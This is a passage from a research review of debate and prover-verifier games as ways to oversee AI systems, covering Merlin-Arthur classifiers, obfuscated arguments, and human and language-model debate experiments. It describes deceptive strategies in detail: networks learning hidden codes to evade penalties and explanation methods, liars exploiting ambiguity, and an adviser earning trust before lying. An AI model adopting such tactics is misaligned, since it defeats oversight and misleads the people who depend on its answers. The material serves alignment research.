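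Wäldchen and colleagues measured this effect on MNIST pictures of the digits 1 to 5. A feature that is equally common in all five digits leaves about 2.3 bits of uncertainty about which digit it came from. If the classifier still names the right digit every time, those 2.3 bits must come from the selector's choice of feature. With only a helpful selector, the classifier's error stayed low even when the features were uninformative, so the two networks had learned a code. The researchers then added a hostile selector and trained the classifier until that selector fooled it less than 5% of the time. The measured information from the choice of feature fell to zero, and the error on small features rose, as expected, since a few pixels could belong to several digits.

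### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

In the full game, Merlin picks a feature of a picture, such as a small set of pixels, to lead the classifier, Arthur, to the correct class. Morgana picks a feature of the same picture to lead Arthur to a wrong class. Arthur receives one feature at a time without knowing who sent it, and either names a class or answers "don't know", an option that R2D2's judge lacked.

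Morgana can exploit the code for boats and islands by sending Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat, which leads him to answer "island". Arthur's safest response to sea or sky is then "don't know", so the code no longer helps Merlin. Merlin does better with a feature that Morgana cannot find in pictures of the other class, such as a boat's hull.

Completeness is the share of pictures that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's features. Soundness is the share on which Morgana fails to make Arthur name a wrong class, so "don't know" counts toward soundness. If Arthur always answers "don't know", soundness is perfect but completeness is zero. Relying on a code can give Arthur perfect completeness with very poor soundness.

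### What the guarantee says and assumes

The guarantee is about precision. Take a random picture, let Merlin pick a feature from it, and find every picture that contains the same feature. The feature's precision is the share of those pictures that belong to the original picture's class. A hull that appears only in boat pictures has a precision of 100%. If the classes are equally common, sea has a precision of 50%. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that Merlin's average precision is at least

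1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

Here ε_c is the share of pictures on which Arthur fails with Merlin's features, and ε_s is the share on which Morgana fools Arthur, each taken for whichever class is worse. B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. An experimenter can measure all three on test data, but κ and α are much harder to know. Suppose both error rates are 5% and the classes are the same size:

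| κ | α | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information about the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 6 | 1 | 71% | 0.13 bits |
| 1 | 0.1 | 61% | 0.03 bits |
| 6 | 0.1 | 19% | None |

Knowing the class would provide one bit of information, so even the best row guarantees only about half of that. The guarantee in the last row is worse than random guessing.

The factor κ, which the paper calls asymmetric feature correlation, measures how unevenly features cluster in the two classes. In the paper's example, one class has six pictures of a single fish, each fish different, and one picture of six fruits. The other class has six pictures of a single fruit, each fruit different, and one picture of all six fish. Each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so no single feature is informative, and each has a precision of 50%. If Merlin sends a fish for the first class and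 a fruit for the second, Arthur is still right on 12 of the 14 pictures. Morgana can use this convention to fool him only on the two pictures with six objects. Completeness and soundness are therefore both 86%. Here κ is 6, because features that are spread over six pictures in one class all occur in a single picture in the other.

Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that words occur independently of each other, which isn't true of real reviews. Wäldchen and colleagues drop that assumption, but they can't calculate κ for realistic data. They prove that κ can't exceed the number of possible features in a picture, but that number grows exponentially with the size of the picture if any set of pixels counts as a feature. In practice, the guarantee depends on their conjecture that Merlin would rarely discover such a code even where one exists, because Merlin would have to find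 the code in the training pictures and the code would have to work on new ones.

The relative success rate, α, compares Morgana's skill with Merlin's. It is the lower of two ratios, one for boats and one for islands. The boat ratio covers only pictures that contain a feature Merlin has used successfully to indicate a boat. It is the rate at which Morgana gets Arthur to answer "boat" on the island pictures in that set, divided by Merlin's rate on the boat pictures. The island ratio is calculated the same way, with boats and islands swapped. Morgana therefore needs to play only about as well as Merlin, not perfectly.

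If Morgana plays perfectly, a simpler theorem applies that doesn't involve κ. When Arthur uses his best strategy, Merlin's features fully determine the class once the pictures on which Arthur fails are removed. In the fish example, he fails on the two crowded pictures. Perfect play is feasible for small tables, since a record with 14 columns has only 3,432 sets of seven columns to check.

### Tests on digits and census records

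To test the bound, Wäldchen and colleagues trained Arthur to tell pictures of 2s from 4s and 6s from 9s. The pictures are simple enough that the researchers could look up which ones shared a feature. One of Merlin's features for a 4 occurred in 13 pictures, all of them 4s, and one for a 2 occurred in 16, all of them 2s.

Measured precision was always above the bound, which the experimenters calculated by assuming that κ and α did not weaken it. The bound was close to the measured value for large features but far below it for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two classes. The close match for large features is probably weaker evidence than it seems, because few pictures share the same large set of pixels, and a feature that occurs in only one picture automatically has a precision of 100%.

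Arthur first learns from whole pictures, and then the program alternates between finding features and updating Arthur, with no player committing to a strategy first. Merlin and Morgana can be trained networks or an optimiser that searches each picture from scratch. With small features, no strategy was both perfectly complete and perfectly sound, and the agents drifted between the two goals during training. Giving soundness more weight stabilised training. The bound applies to the players at any point in training, so it doesn't require an equilibrium.

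The second experiment tested whether Merlin could hide that Arthur's decisions were based on sex. The experimenters used census records to train Arthur to accept only men, and let Merlin reveal one column of each record. They penalised Merlin for revealing the sex column. Without Morgana's influence on training, Merlin signalled sex in code by revealing education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur could still discriminate. When the experimenters required at least 90% soundness, Merlin went back to revealing sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty stopped Merlin from revealing sex, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%.

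Because 45% is close to chance, Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that the discrimination had stopped. That conclusion may be too strong, since "don't know" counts as a failure. An Arthur that is right 45% of the time and abstains on the rest would still be sorting many people by sex. But the figure is far lower than in the team's test of ordinary explanation methods. The team trained networks to hide their use of the sex column from six such methods, and these networks still identified sex about 98% of the time, compared with 75% for a network without access to that column.

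The experimenters had removed the columns for marital status and relationship, which correlate strongly with sex. When they put them back, Merlin mostly revealed the relationship column and Arthur reached 71%, even with the larger penalty and the soundness requirement. This is consistent with the theorem, because relationship is informative about sex. The theorem guarantees that a revealed feature is informative, but it may not be a fair or causal reason. The sand in the previous section's camel example would also pass if most camels in the data stood on sand.

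### Why the guarantee does not carry over to debate

Wäldchen and colleagues also looked at whether debate could offer the same guarantee, and constructed a counterexample in which each item is an ordered pair of numbers. The pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6) belong to one class, and (3, 2), (5, 4) and (7, 6) to the other. Every number except 1 and 7 occurs once in each class, so by itself it gives no information about the class.

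In the debate version, Merlin and Morgana each reveal one number from the same pair, and Arthur sees both. Merlin always reveals the smaller number, and Arthur picks the pair with the largest sum among those that fit what it sees. If the pair is (3, 4), Merlin reveals the 3. That also fits (3, 2), but Arthur correctly picks (3, 4) because its sum is larger. Morgana can reveal the 4, repeat the 3 or reveal nothing, and Arthur is right each time.

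The code fails in the Merlin-Arthur game because Arthur must sometimes decide from Morgana's evidence alone. When the pair is (3, 2), Morgana can send only the 3, and Arthur wrongly answers (3, 4). A debate judge always hears from the honest side too, which protects the verdict but also lets the code keep working.

This matters more when debate is used to explain an answer than to obtain one. Irving and colleagues wanted a judge to reach true answers, which this judge always does. The code works only if the judge has learned it, so it could not have arisen with the frozen judge in the 2018 digit game.

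### Who should commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gave the helpful and hostile roles to a single prover. The prover always argues that the answer to a question is "yes", so it helps the verifier when the correct answer is "yes" and misleads it when the correct answer is "no". The consultant in the 2026 image experiments had a similar double role, because it named whichever label it could best support. It could have used a code to "prove" any label, which may be why the judges trained on its evidence remained useful.

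Anil and colleagues studied how equilibrium outcomes depend on who commits to a strategy first and when the players learn which problem they face.

| Order | What an equilibrium guarantees |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits before it learns the problem, prover commits after the verifier | A complete and sound way of checking proofs |
| Both commit at once, then learn the problem | Nothing by itself: good protocols are equilibria, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover |
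| Prover commits first, then the verifier, then both learn the problem | Nothing: the prover does best by being vague |
| Verifier learns the problem before it commits | Nothing: the verifier can simply commit to that problem's answer |

A toy task explains the third row. The prover sees a 0 or a 1 and wants the verifier to answer 1. It can report the true digit or send a meaningless symbol, but it can't report the wrong digit. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to 1. If the prover commits to reporting every digit, the verifier becomes certain whenever the digit is 0, and the prover's loss is infinite. If it always sends a meaningless symbol, the verifier gives each digit a 50% chance, and the prover's loss is one bit. A prover that has to commit first therefore prefers to reveal nothing. Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches this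 outcome when the prover leads. When both players learn together and the verifier learns faster, gradient descent finds the honest protocol instead.

Their experiments used ordinary alternating updates rather than the verifier-first game that the theory favours. In one, each picture was a 10-by-10 grid containing a red or a blue plus sign, and the prover always argued for blue. The verifier could look at only part of the picture but received a message from the prover. The prover learned to send the position of the blue plus or, if there was none, of the patch that looked most like one. The verifier learned to look there and reject false claims. These messages worked because the verifier could check the place they pointed to, whereas the one-bit symbols in the 2026 image experiments added almost nothing.

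Training produced the intended protocol, but the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout. Anil and colleagues report the best checkpoint from the best of four runs.

In the theorem of Chang and colleagues, the honest selector commits first, the rival responds and the judge adapts to both. This order does no harm because the honest selector gains when the judge is right. In practice, Chang and colleagues also updated the networks in turn. They fixed the length of training in advance, at about 15 passes through the data, because their validation data had no annotated evidence they could use to decide when to stop. The close match with human annotations on most reviews suggests that training worked but doesn't show that the players reached an equilibrium.

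### Debate on a task that rewards questions

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compared debate directly with other protocols. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs, each with 7 to 11 nodes, were the same apart from node order. The verifier was a small network that could not solve every case alone. The provers were larger networks, and every message was a choice of nodes.

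In the team's own protocol, the verifier exchanges several messages with one prover. After training, the verifiers in this protocol were nearly perfect on valid instances, presumably the pairs that do match. The single-message game from Anil and colleagues brought no improvement, and neither did debate or a protocol with two cooperating provers that could not communicate with each other. Theoretical power did not predict what the networks would learn, since debate is in theory as powerful as the team's protocol, and the one with cooperating provers is more powerful than either.

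Hammond and Adam-Day attribute the result mainly to the task, which has a simple solution. The verifier picks a random node in one graph and asks the prover for its counterpart in the other. If the prover can return a similar node, the graphs probably match. In the single-message game, the verifier cannot ask this question, and having two provers makes the method harder to learn. Debate's failure here is therefore weak evidence against debate on other tasks, but it shows that adding a second prover can make training harder.

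Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a strategy is a valid proof system exactly when it is approximately an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first and both sides care about the worst case. In the experiment, each network learned separately with PPO, as in the noughts-and-crosses runs. They acknowledge that they didn't use the more advanced methods they describe for reaching that equilibrium. The networks found a useful protocol, but its accuracy doesn't show that it was the equilibrium in the theorem.

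They also varied the size of the verifier. A trained prover had the largest advantage over one that sent random nodes when the verifier was too weak to solve the task alone but strong enough to learn to use the prover's answers. The smallest verifiers couldn't solve the task even with help. Elasky and colleagues found a similar threshold for language models acting as judges.

### When the hostile prover is too weak

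In complexity theory, soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim. An experiment measures only how often one attacker failed. Suppose each picture has 1,000 possible features, exactly one of which would fool Arthur, and Morgana tries 20 at random. Morgana succeeds about 2% of the time, so Arthur looks 98% sound, although a perfect attacker would fool it on every picture.

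This is why α appears in the bound, but calculating α requires knowing which pictures contain a feature that Morgana could have used. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest giving Morgana an algorithm at least as powerful as Merlin's. In their mixed set-up, Merlin was a trained network and Morgana searched each test picture directly, which put Merlin at a disadvantage and made the bound pessimistic. Two trained networks are more evenly matched, but a network playing Morgana can diverge when Arthur has no weakness to exploit, and it then needs time to recover when one appears. Until it recovers, a high soundness score may only mean that Morgana has stopped working. Chang and colleagues used one network for both the honest selector and its rival, with an input that sets its role, which should help keep their strengths similar.

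Equal computing power isn't always enough, because the hostile prover may have a harder problem to solve. In another example from Wäldchen and colleagues, every picture in one class has a few bright pixels whose values add up to a fixed total. Pictures in the other class contain the same pixels hidden among many others. Merlin can show all the bright pixels in a picture of the first kind, but Morgana has to find a subset with the right total, a problem with no known fast solution. If she fails, Arthur could look perfectly sound even though the pixels are uninformative. Wäldchen and colleagues expect such extreme cases to be rare in real data.

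Anil and colleagues tested their verifiers by freezing them, then training the prover further against them. In a separate test, they optimised each message directly against the frozen verifier. This approach also prevents the verifier from relying on a "tell", an accidental habit of the prover that reveals the right answer. On the plus-sign task, the verifier rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of the optimised messages. A verifier trained with a purely helpful prover rejected none. These figures are labelled precision in the tables, but they must be specificity, the share of false claims rejected, because a verifier that accepts everything would have a precision of about 50% on balanced data. Anil and colleagues caution that hard-to-find false proofs may still exist.

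Later work has applied these games to language models, where the hostile prover's strength remains a problem. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) requires the verifier to resist only hostile provers from the same model family as the helpful one. This restriction makes the requirement testable, but it leaves out hostile provers built on stronger models. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the helpful prover's job between two models. A fixed model solves the problem, and a second model, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution so that the verifier can check it, without changing the answer.

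Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from commercial classifiers, such as those used in hiring, and that auditors could test soundness with their own Morgana. This would work only if the auditor's Morgana were as capable as the company's Merlin. A supervisor of a very capable AI system would likewise need an attacker as strong as the system under test. In debate, both debaters can be copies of the same network, which is a simple way to provide such an attacker.

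## People as debaters and judges

People can make large claims, answer objections and lie fluently, which the agents in the pixel, graph and quotation games could not do. In the R2D2 quiz and in the reading tests by Perez and colleagues, people judged evidence that machines had picked. In several other experiments people also wrote the arguments, so the results don't depend on how any language model argues.

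### A cat, a dog and one pixel

Alongside the digit game, Irving and colleagues built a prototype website for a game between people. Two debaters can see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge cannot. One argues for the correct animal and the other for the wrong one. They can write whatever they like and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater may reveal only one pixel during the debate and cannot falsify it.

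In the paper's example, Alice truthfully says that the picture shows a cat and draws a small rectangle around its green eye. Bob, who is lying, says that it shows a dog in grass and that the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle around the spot. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel and Bob has no plausible explanation left, and then Alice reveals that pixel.

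One pixel is enough because the judge learns mostly from the threat of revealing it. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can win by revealing it. So if he leaves it hidden, the judge can infer that she told the truth. In the digit game, the debaters made no such claims for an opponent to challenge.

Irving and colleagues played the game only informally and left formal tests to future work. They found it "extremely difficult to lie" once the players knew how to play, and the honest player usually won, but they do not report the number of games or the win rate. The subject was also easy, since every judge already knew what a cat's eye looks like and lacked only the picture.

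### Physics puzzles and evasive answers

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a harder test they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The judge had all the facts but, unlike the debaters, did not understand the physics, which makes this test closer to the intended use of debate than a test with a hidden picture.

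The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. It first planned to show debates to online workers and compare their accuracy with two baselines, one before they read anything and one after they read a single explanation of a right or wrong answer. It dropped this plan partly because such workers tend to rush. But debates still didn't work reliably when smart, motivated judges questioned the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate.

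The team then stopped collecting statistics and instead changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win. Its reports therefore give no accuracy figures, but they are useful for the tactics they record.

| The liar's tactic | The rule that the team added |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Each round covers one disputed claim, and the last round decides the debate |
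| Making true claims that mislead when combined | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Using one phrase in two senses | Debaters can cross-examine each other |
| Overstating how certain a claim is | Scores depend on the probabilities that debaters state |
| Returning to the same question again and again | Choosing the next topic costs part of a debater's score |

Honest debaters found ambiguity especially hard to counter. In one debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. Displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but this doesn't show that water spills. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make the water spill, but there is no such increase. The liar could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent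 attacked, and the honest debater often couldn't explain the switch within the 250 characters each side had per argument.

Cross-examination addresses this by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the claim, about what the claim means. The copy has no information about which step is under attack. If it answers consistently, the honest debater attacks whichever step is false under that meaning. If it contradicts itself, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, cross-examination lets debate solve the problems in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE.

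The team couldn't save a copy of a human debater, so they tried a substitute. When an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the original claim and replayed the debate from there. This relies on both players acting in good faith, including the one whose job is to deceive, so it can't show how well the rule would work against a determined liar.

Overstated certainty is easier to fix. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and an honest debater says so while a liar says 99.99%. The liar's figure looks better every time the claim turns out to be true, so a debater who only wants to win as often as possible should exaggerate. A scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes removes this incentive.

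### A flaw that neither side can find

One problem survived all these changes. It appeared when Barnes argued both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. Without friction, water from both pipes had to go equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But under Bernoulli's principle, pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, so the dishonest side could argue that the pressure differed between the pipes and that higher pressure would send the water farther. On the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistaken step.

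In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano coined the term "obfuscated argument" and worked out how a liar can create one on purpose. The liar picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The liar then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and supports both statements in the same way.

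A version in formal logic shows why this works. Suppose the liar must defend a false statement, F. It picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is equally likely to be true or false. It then claims "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, the false claim is "if A, then F", and if A is false, the false claim is "A". The liar now supports these two claims with four others, using two more unsettled statements, B and C:

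1. If B, then A.
2. If claim 1 is true, then A.
3. If C, then (if A, then F).
4. If claim 3 is true, then (if A, then F).

Claims 1 and 2 together imply A, and claims 3 and 4 together imply "if A, then F". The reasoning is valid, so at least one of the four claims must be false, and in fact exactly one is:

| The facts, which neither debater knows | The false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | 1 |
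| A is false and B is false | 2 |
| A is true and C is true | 3 |
| A is true and C is false | 4 |

The honest debater knows that F is false, and therefore that one of the claims is false too, but has only a one-in-four chance of picking it. After ten layers, one of 1,024 claims is false, and the chance of picking it falls below 0.1%. The liar doesn't know which claim is false either, but can make the argument without knowing.

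The judge has no good way to handle long arguments whose flaws are hard to find. If an argument stands until the opponent finds its flaw, the liar nearly always wins. If the judge instead distrusts every long argument that the opponent calls flawed, the honest debater loses whenever the truth needs a long argument, because the liar can call that argument flawed too. Honest arguments about the physics puzzles were also long. Barnes and Christiano had written out less than half of one, and it already had around 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

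They believed they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. But they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so some flaws may be easier to find than they thought. The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-flowing debates, where a liar can already do well by being vague.

Still, the problem undermines debate's main appeal in theory. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a short debate could verify an argument far too large for anyone to write down. They concluded that when debaters have limited computation, a judge can essentially trust only arguments that the debaters could have written out and checked in full. The evidence games could not have revealed this problem because they had no sub-claims.

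### Arguments for readers in a hurry

A group at New York University tested debate on reading comprehension, where the experimenters know the right answers and can count how often judges find them. They used QuALITY, a collection of hard questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories. For each question, the writers wrote an argument of up to 500 characters for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, each with one to three quotations. They earned a $0.10 bonus for every judge who accepted a right answer they had defended, and $0.50 for every judge who accepted a wrong one. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to search the story and choose between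 the two answers.

On the largest group of questions, about half the total, the judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with the quotations and the arguments. The order was the same in the two smaller groups. Pointing judges to the right parts of the story seems to have helped, but explaining why those parts mattered did not. Of the 91 judges who answered a later survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them after finding them too misleading.

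The two arguments in that study were independent, so neither exposed a flaw in the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of replies, in which other professional writers attacked the existing arguments and could earn bonuses for persuading judges. This time the judges were 16 freelancers who had performed well in a pilot. They had five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. The table shows their final judgements under two bonus schemes.

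| When abstaining paid best | What the judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% confidence | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Below 60% confidence | Quotations, arguments and replies | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Below 75% confidence | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Below 75% confidence | Quotations, arguments and replies | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

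The arguments made no statistically significant difference. Under the stricter scheme, judges who gave an answer were right 83% of the time with or without the arguments.

Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and replies, and the average was above 7 out of 10 whether the writer was defending the right answer or the wrong one. They found that 90% of the replies defending the right answer and 85% of those defending the wrong one clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack. The questions may have been part of the problem, because some asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and a reasonable reader could defend either answer.

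### Two experts against one

Michael and colleagues used the same collection of questions but hid the story from the judge. The 19 debaters and judges included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team and six members of the research team. The debaters, who had read the story, could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer. The judge could also ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

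In the consultancy condition, the lone expert had twice as much space per turn as each debater, so the total was the same.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| New quotation per round, in characters | 362 | 402 |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

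The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge chose to continue. Someone who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Judges in consultancies were right 74% of the time but scored worse than if they had read nothing. The rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A judge who gives the right answer a probability of 5% scores about −4.3 before the penalty for length.

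Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. If half of the sessions had an honest consultant, judges must have been right in about 88% of those. Judges were therefore nearly as accurate with debate as with honest advice, and they didn't have to know who was honest. Perez and colleagues saw a similar pattern with sentences picked by a machine.

The ten-point lead is uncertain. With this many sessions, the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. Participants had also practised debate for longer, because the team added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after data collection began. The lead remained after a statistical adjustment for who the judges were, but was only just significant by the usual standard.

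Judges made different mistakes in debates than in consultancies. They reached the wrong verdict in roughly 25 sessions of each kind, and Michael and colleagues often found several causes for one mistake. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater neglected important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed the honest debater's clear argument. In a third of the failed debates, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, before either debater could respond.

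Some of these mistakes look avoidable, since judges could, for instance, wait one more round before deciding. Michael and colleagues also expect more skilled debaters to use their evidence better, though they acknowledge dishonest debaters would improve too. Overconfidence may be harder to correct. When judges in debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in these debates, probably because a debater can often settle a dispute about a story by quoting the relevant lines. Debaters can't do this in a dispute about the pressure in a pipe, so obfuscation may still be a problem there.

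### Why the reading studies disagree

These studies made different comparisons, so their results could both hold even though they seem to contradict each other. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations and some time to read the story. Michael and colleagues tested whether two experts are better than one for a judge who cannot see the story at all.

Each study also lacks a control that the other had. Parrish and colleagues had no lone expert, and Michael and colleagues had no judges who read both sides' quotations without the arguments. Perhaps their debates worked mainly because each side supplied quotations that the other would have left out. Consultants quoted slightly more text per round than debaters did, so the amount of quoted text can't explain debate's lead over consultancy, but having quotations from both sides might.

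Michael and colleagues suggest that differences in design may have helped their debates. Judges couldn't skim the story, so they had to rely on the debaters, but judges could also ask questions. In pilot debates without these questions, judges were sometimes confused about basic points that nobody cleared up, and debates often ended too early because the honest debater overestimated the strength of their case.

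The remaining difference is that a debate could always go on for another round. In the two-turn study, the exchange ended after one person wrote an argument and another attacked it, so the writer never had to defend an exaggeration. This seems the most important difference for the theory of debate, which relies on debaters expecting their opponents to expose lies. But no experiment changed these features one at a time, and the participants also differed, so the evidence can't show which feature mattered most.

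### Chess with two bad advisers

*Deception Chess*, a write-up from November 2023, describes a small trial that used the result of a chess game instead of a judge's verdict. A weak player, advised by three stronger players, faced a computer program of intermediate strength. One adviser was honest, and the other two secretly wanted the player to lose. They all discussed the moves in a shared chat.

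The player won, but guessed with 70% confidence that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. That deceiver had given good advice for most of the game to build trust, and the computer blundered before the deceiver could betray the player. At one point, the deceiver invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, to talk the player out of what looked like the best move. Later analysis showed that the worry was correct and that the honest adviser had recommended the worse move. Near the end, the honest adviser proposed a sacrifice to reach a simpler, winning position, but everyone found it suspicious, so the player chose another move.

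In a second game, a beginner with stronger advisers lost to a weaker program. Short of time, the beginner captured a piece on a deceiver's advice, even though the honest adviser protested that it was a terrible mistake. The beginner had also misread chess notation several times, and these errors could have lost the game without deception.

The organiser completed only these two games. Neither included a player with only honest advisers or a player without advice, so they can't show how much the deception hurt the players' results. They do illustrate a tactic that the other experiments mostly prevented, in which an adviser earns trust over many decisions and then uses it to make one lie believable. A debate over a single question leaves little time for this, but an AI system that advises someone for months would have plenty.

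### What people can show about stronger debaters

When people debate, the protocol's failures are better evidence about future AI debaters than its successes are. If a physicist can defend a false answer by shifting the meaning of "iceberg" or hiding one flaw among many steps, a capable AI system could do the same. But if human debaters don't find a winning lie, one may still exist. Michael and colleagues say that their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily, and that finding such strategies may require AI systems that debate well.

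Part of this gap is a difference in effort. The program in the 2018 digit game tried 10,000 continuations before revealing each pixel, while a student in the reading study wrote a few hundred characters and competed for a leaderboard place. Training could put an AI debater through far more debates than any student will ever have and reward it whenever a new trick worked.

People also differ in how willingly and how well they lie. Irving and colleagues advised assigning the dishonest role at random because both players might otherwise prefer to be honest. People who accept the role can still give themselves away in ways an AI might not. In the reading study, dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the software held back both sides' latest speeches until both were ready.

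Some debaters in the honest role misread the story, and at least one lied deliberately because it seemed likely to help. Michael and colleagues therefore dropped the original rule that a debater caught lying must lose. That rule might work better with AI debaters that rarely make accidental mistakes, but experiments with human debaters can't test this.

Differences in skill between people also make the results harder to interpret, a problem that debates between copies of one AI system would avoid. If one student understands a story better than the other, that student can win with the worse answer. Judges varied in skill too, and the two best judged 36 debates between them and were right in all of them.

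The choice of questions may be the main limitation of these experiments. Barnes and colleagues tried a puzzle about the strange behaviour of a slinky, a loose toy spring. Videos clearly showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation, so the team avoided such questions. A powerful AI system may similarly produce many correct answers from patterns in a great deal of data without having an argument to offer a judge.

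## Whether debates between language models followed the same pattern

Most recent research on debate uses language models, which can write arguments, answer an opponent and act as judge. Their debates are closer to what Irving and colleagues wanted than games with pixels or graph paths are, and they can be used to check the findings from those games.

### When only the debaters can see the evidence

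The pixel game and the student debates suggested that the truth has an advantage when a judge depends on the debaters for information. Early experiments with language models gave similar results. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, hid a story from the judge, as Michael and colleagues had done, and found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues also found that debate beat consultancy when the judge couldn't see the text. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered alone.

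*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) extended this test to images. Four vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, answered questions about pictures. When two models gave different answers, each defended its own for two rounds before a judge that could not see the picture and had only the arguments and a description from each debater. In consultancy, the judge questioned one model and had one description. The table covers only the questions on which models disagreed.

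| Model | Judge accuracy, debate | Judge accuracy, consultancy | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 60.5% | 59.9% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 58.6% | 55.3% | 45.2% |
| Molmo-D | 58.7% | 51.7% | 37.7% |
| Molmo-O | 59.3% | 46.5% | 30.7% |

Debate beat consultancy with every model, but by less than a point with the best one, Qwen2.5-VL. The main benefit of debate here was that the judge didn't need to know which model to trust. As consultants, the other three models persuaded the judge more often than they were right, while in debates their win rates roughly matched their accuracy.

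Part of debate's lead may come from the second description rather than the arguments, because no condition gave the judge both descriptions without the arguments. The judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason, while the debaters had about 7 billion parameters each. The judge could not process images but probably did not lack reasoning ability, so the experiment tests almost only the effect of an information gap.

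*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* instead tests a gap in ability between debaters and judges, with no source hidden from the judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about little-known technologies, such as mirror life, before non-expert judges. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

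These percentages imply only 92 judges in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy. The debate group also started below 50%, so it would have improved by almost nine points if everyone had guessed at random the second time. Its final 57.6% is less than eight points above chance, too small a margin to establish firmly with 92 judges. Combining several judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, helped more, raising group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

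### How easily one adviser misleads the judge

In the 2026 image experiments, debate clearly beat a strong consultant when the judge was frozen, but not when the judge had trained on the game. Debate's lead over consultancy should therefore be largest when a consultant can easily mislead the judge.

A study of people with strong prior beliefs fits this pattern well. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged factual claims about the disease after questioning either two GPT-4o advisers that argued opposite sides or a single adviser that defended a randomly assigned answer. The advisers could cite reference sources.

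| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

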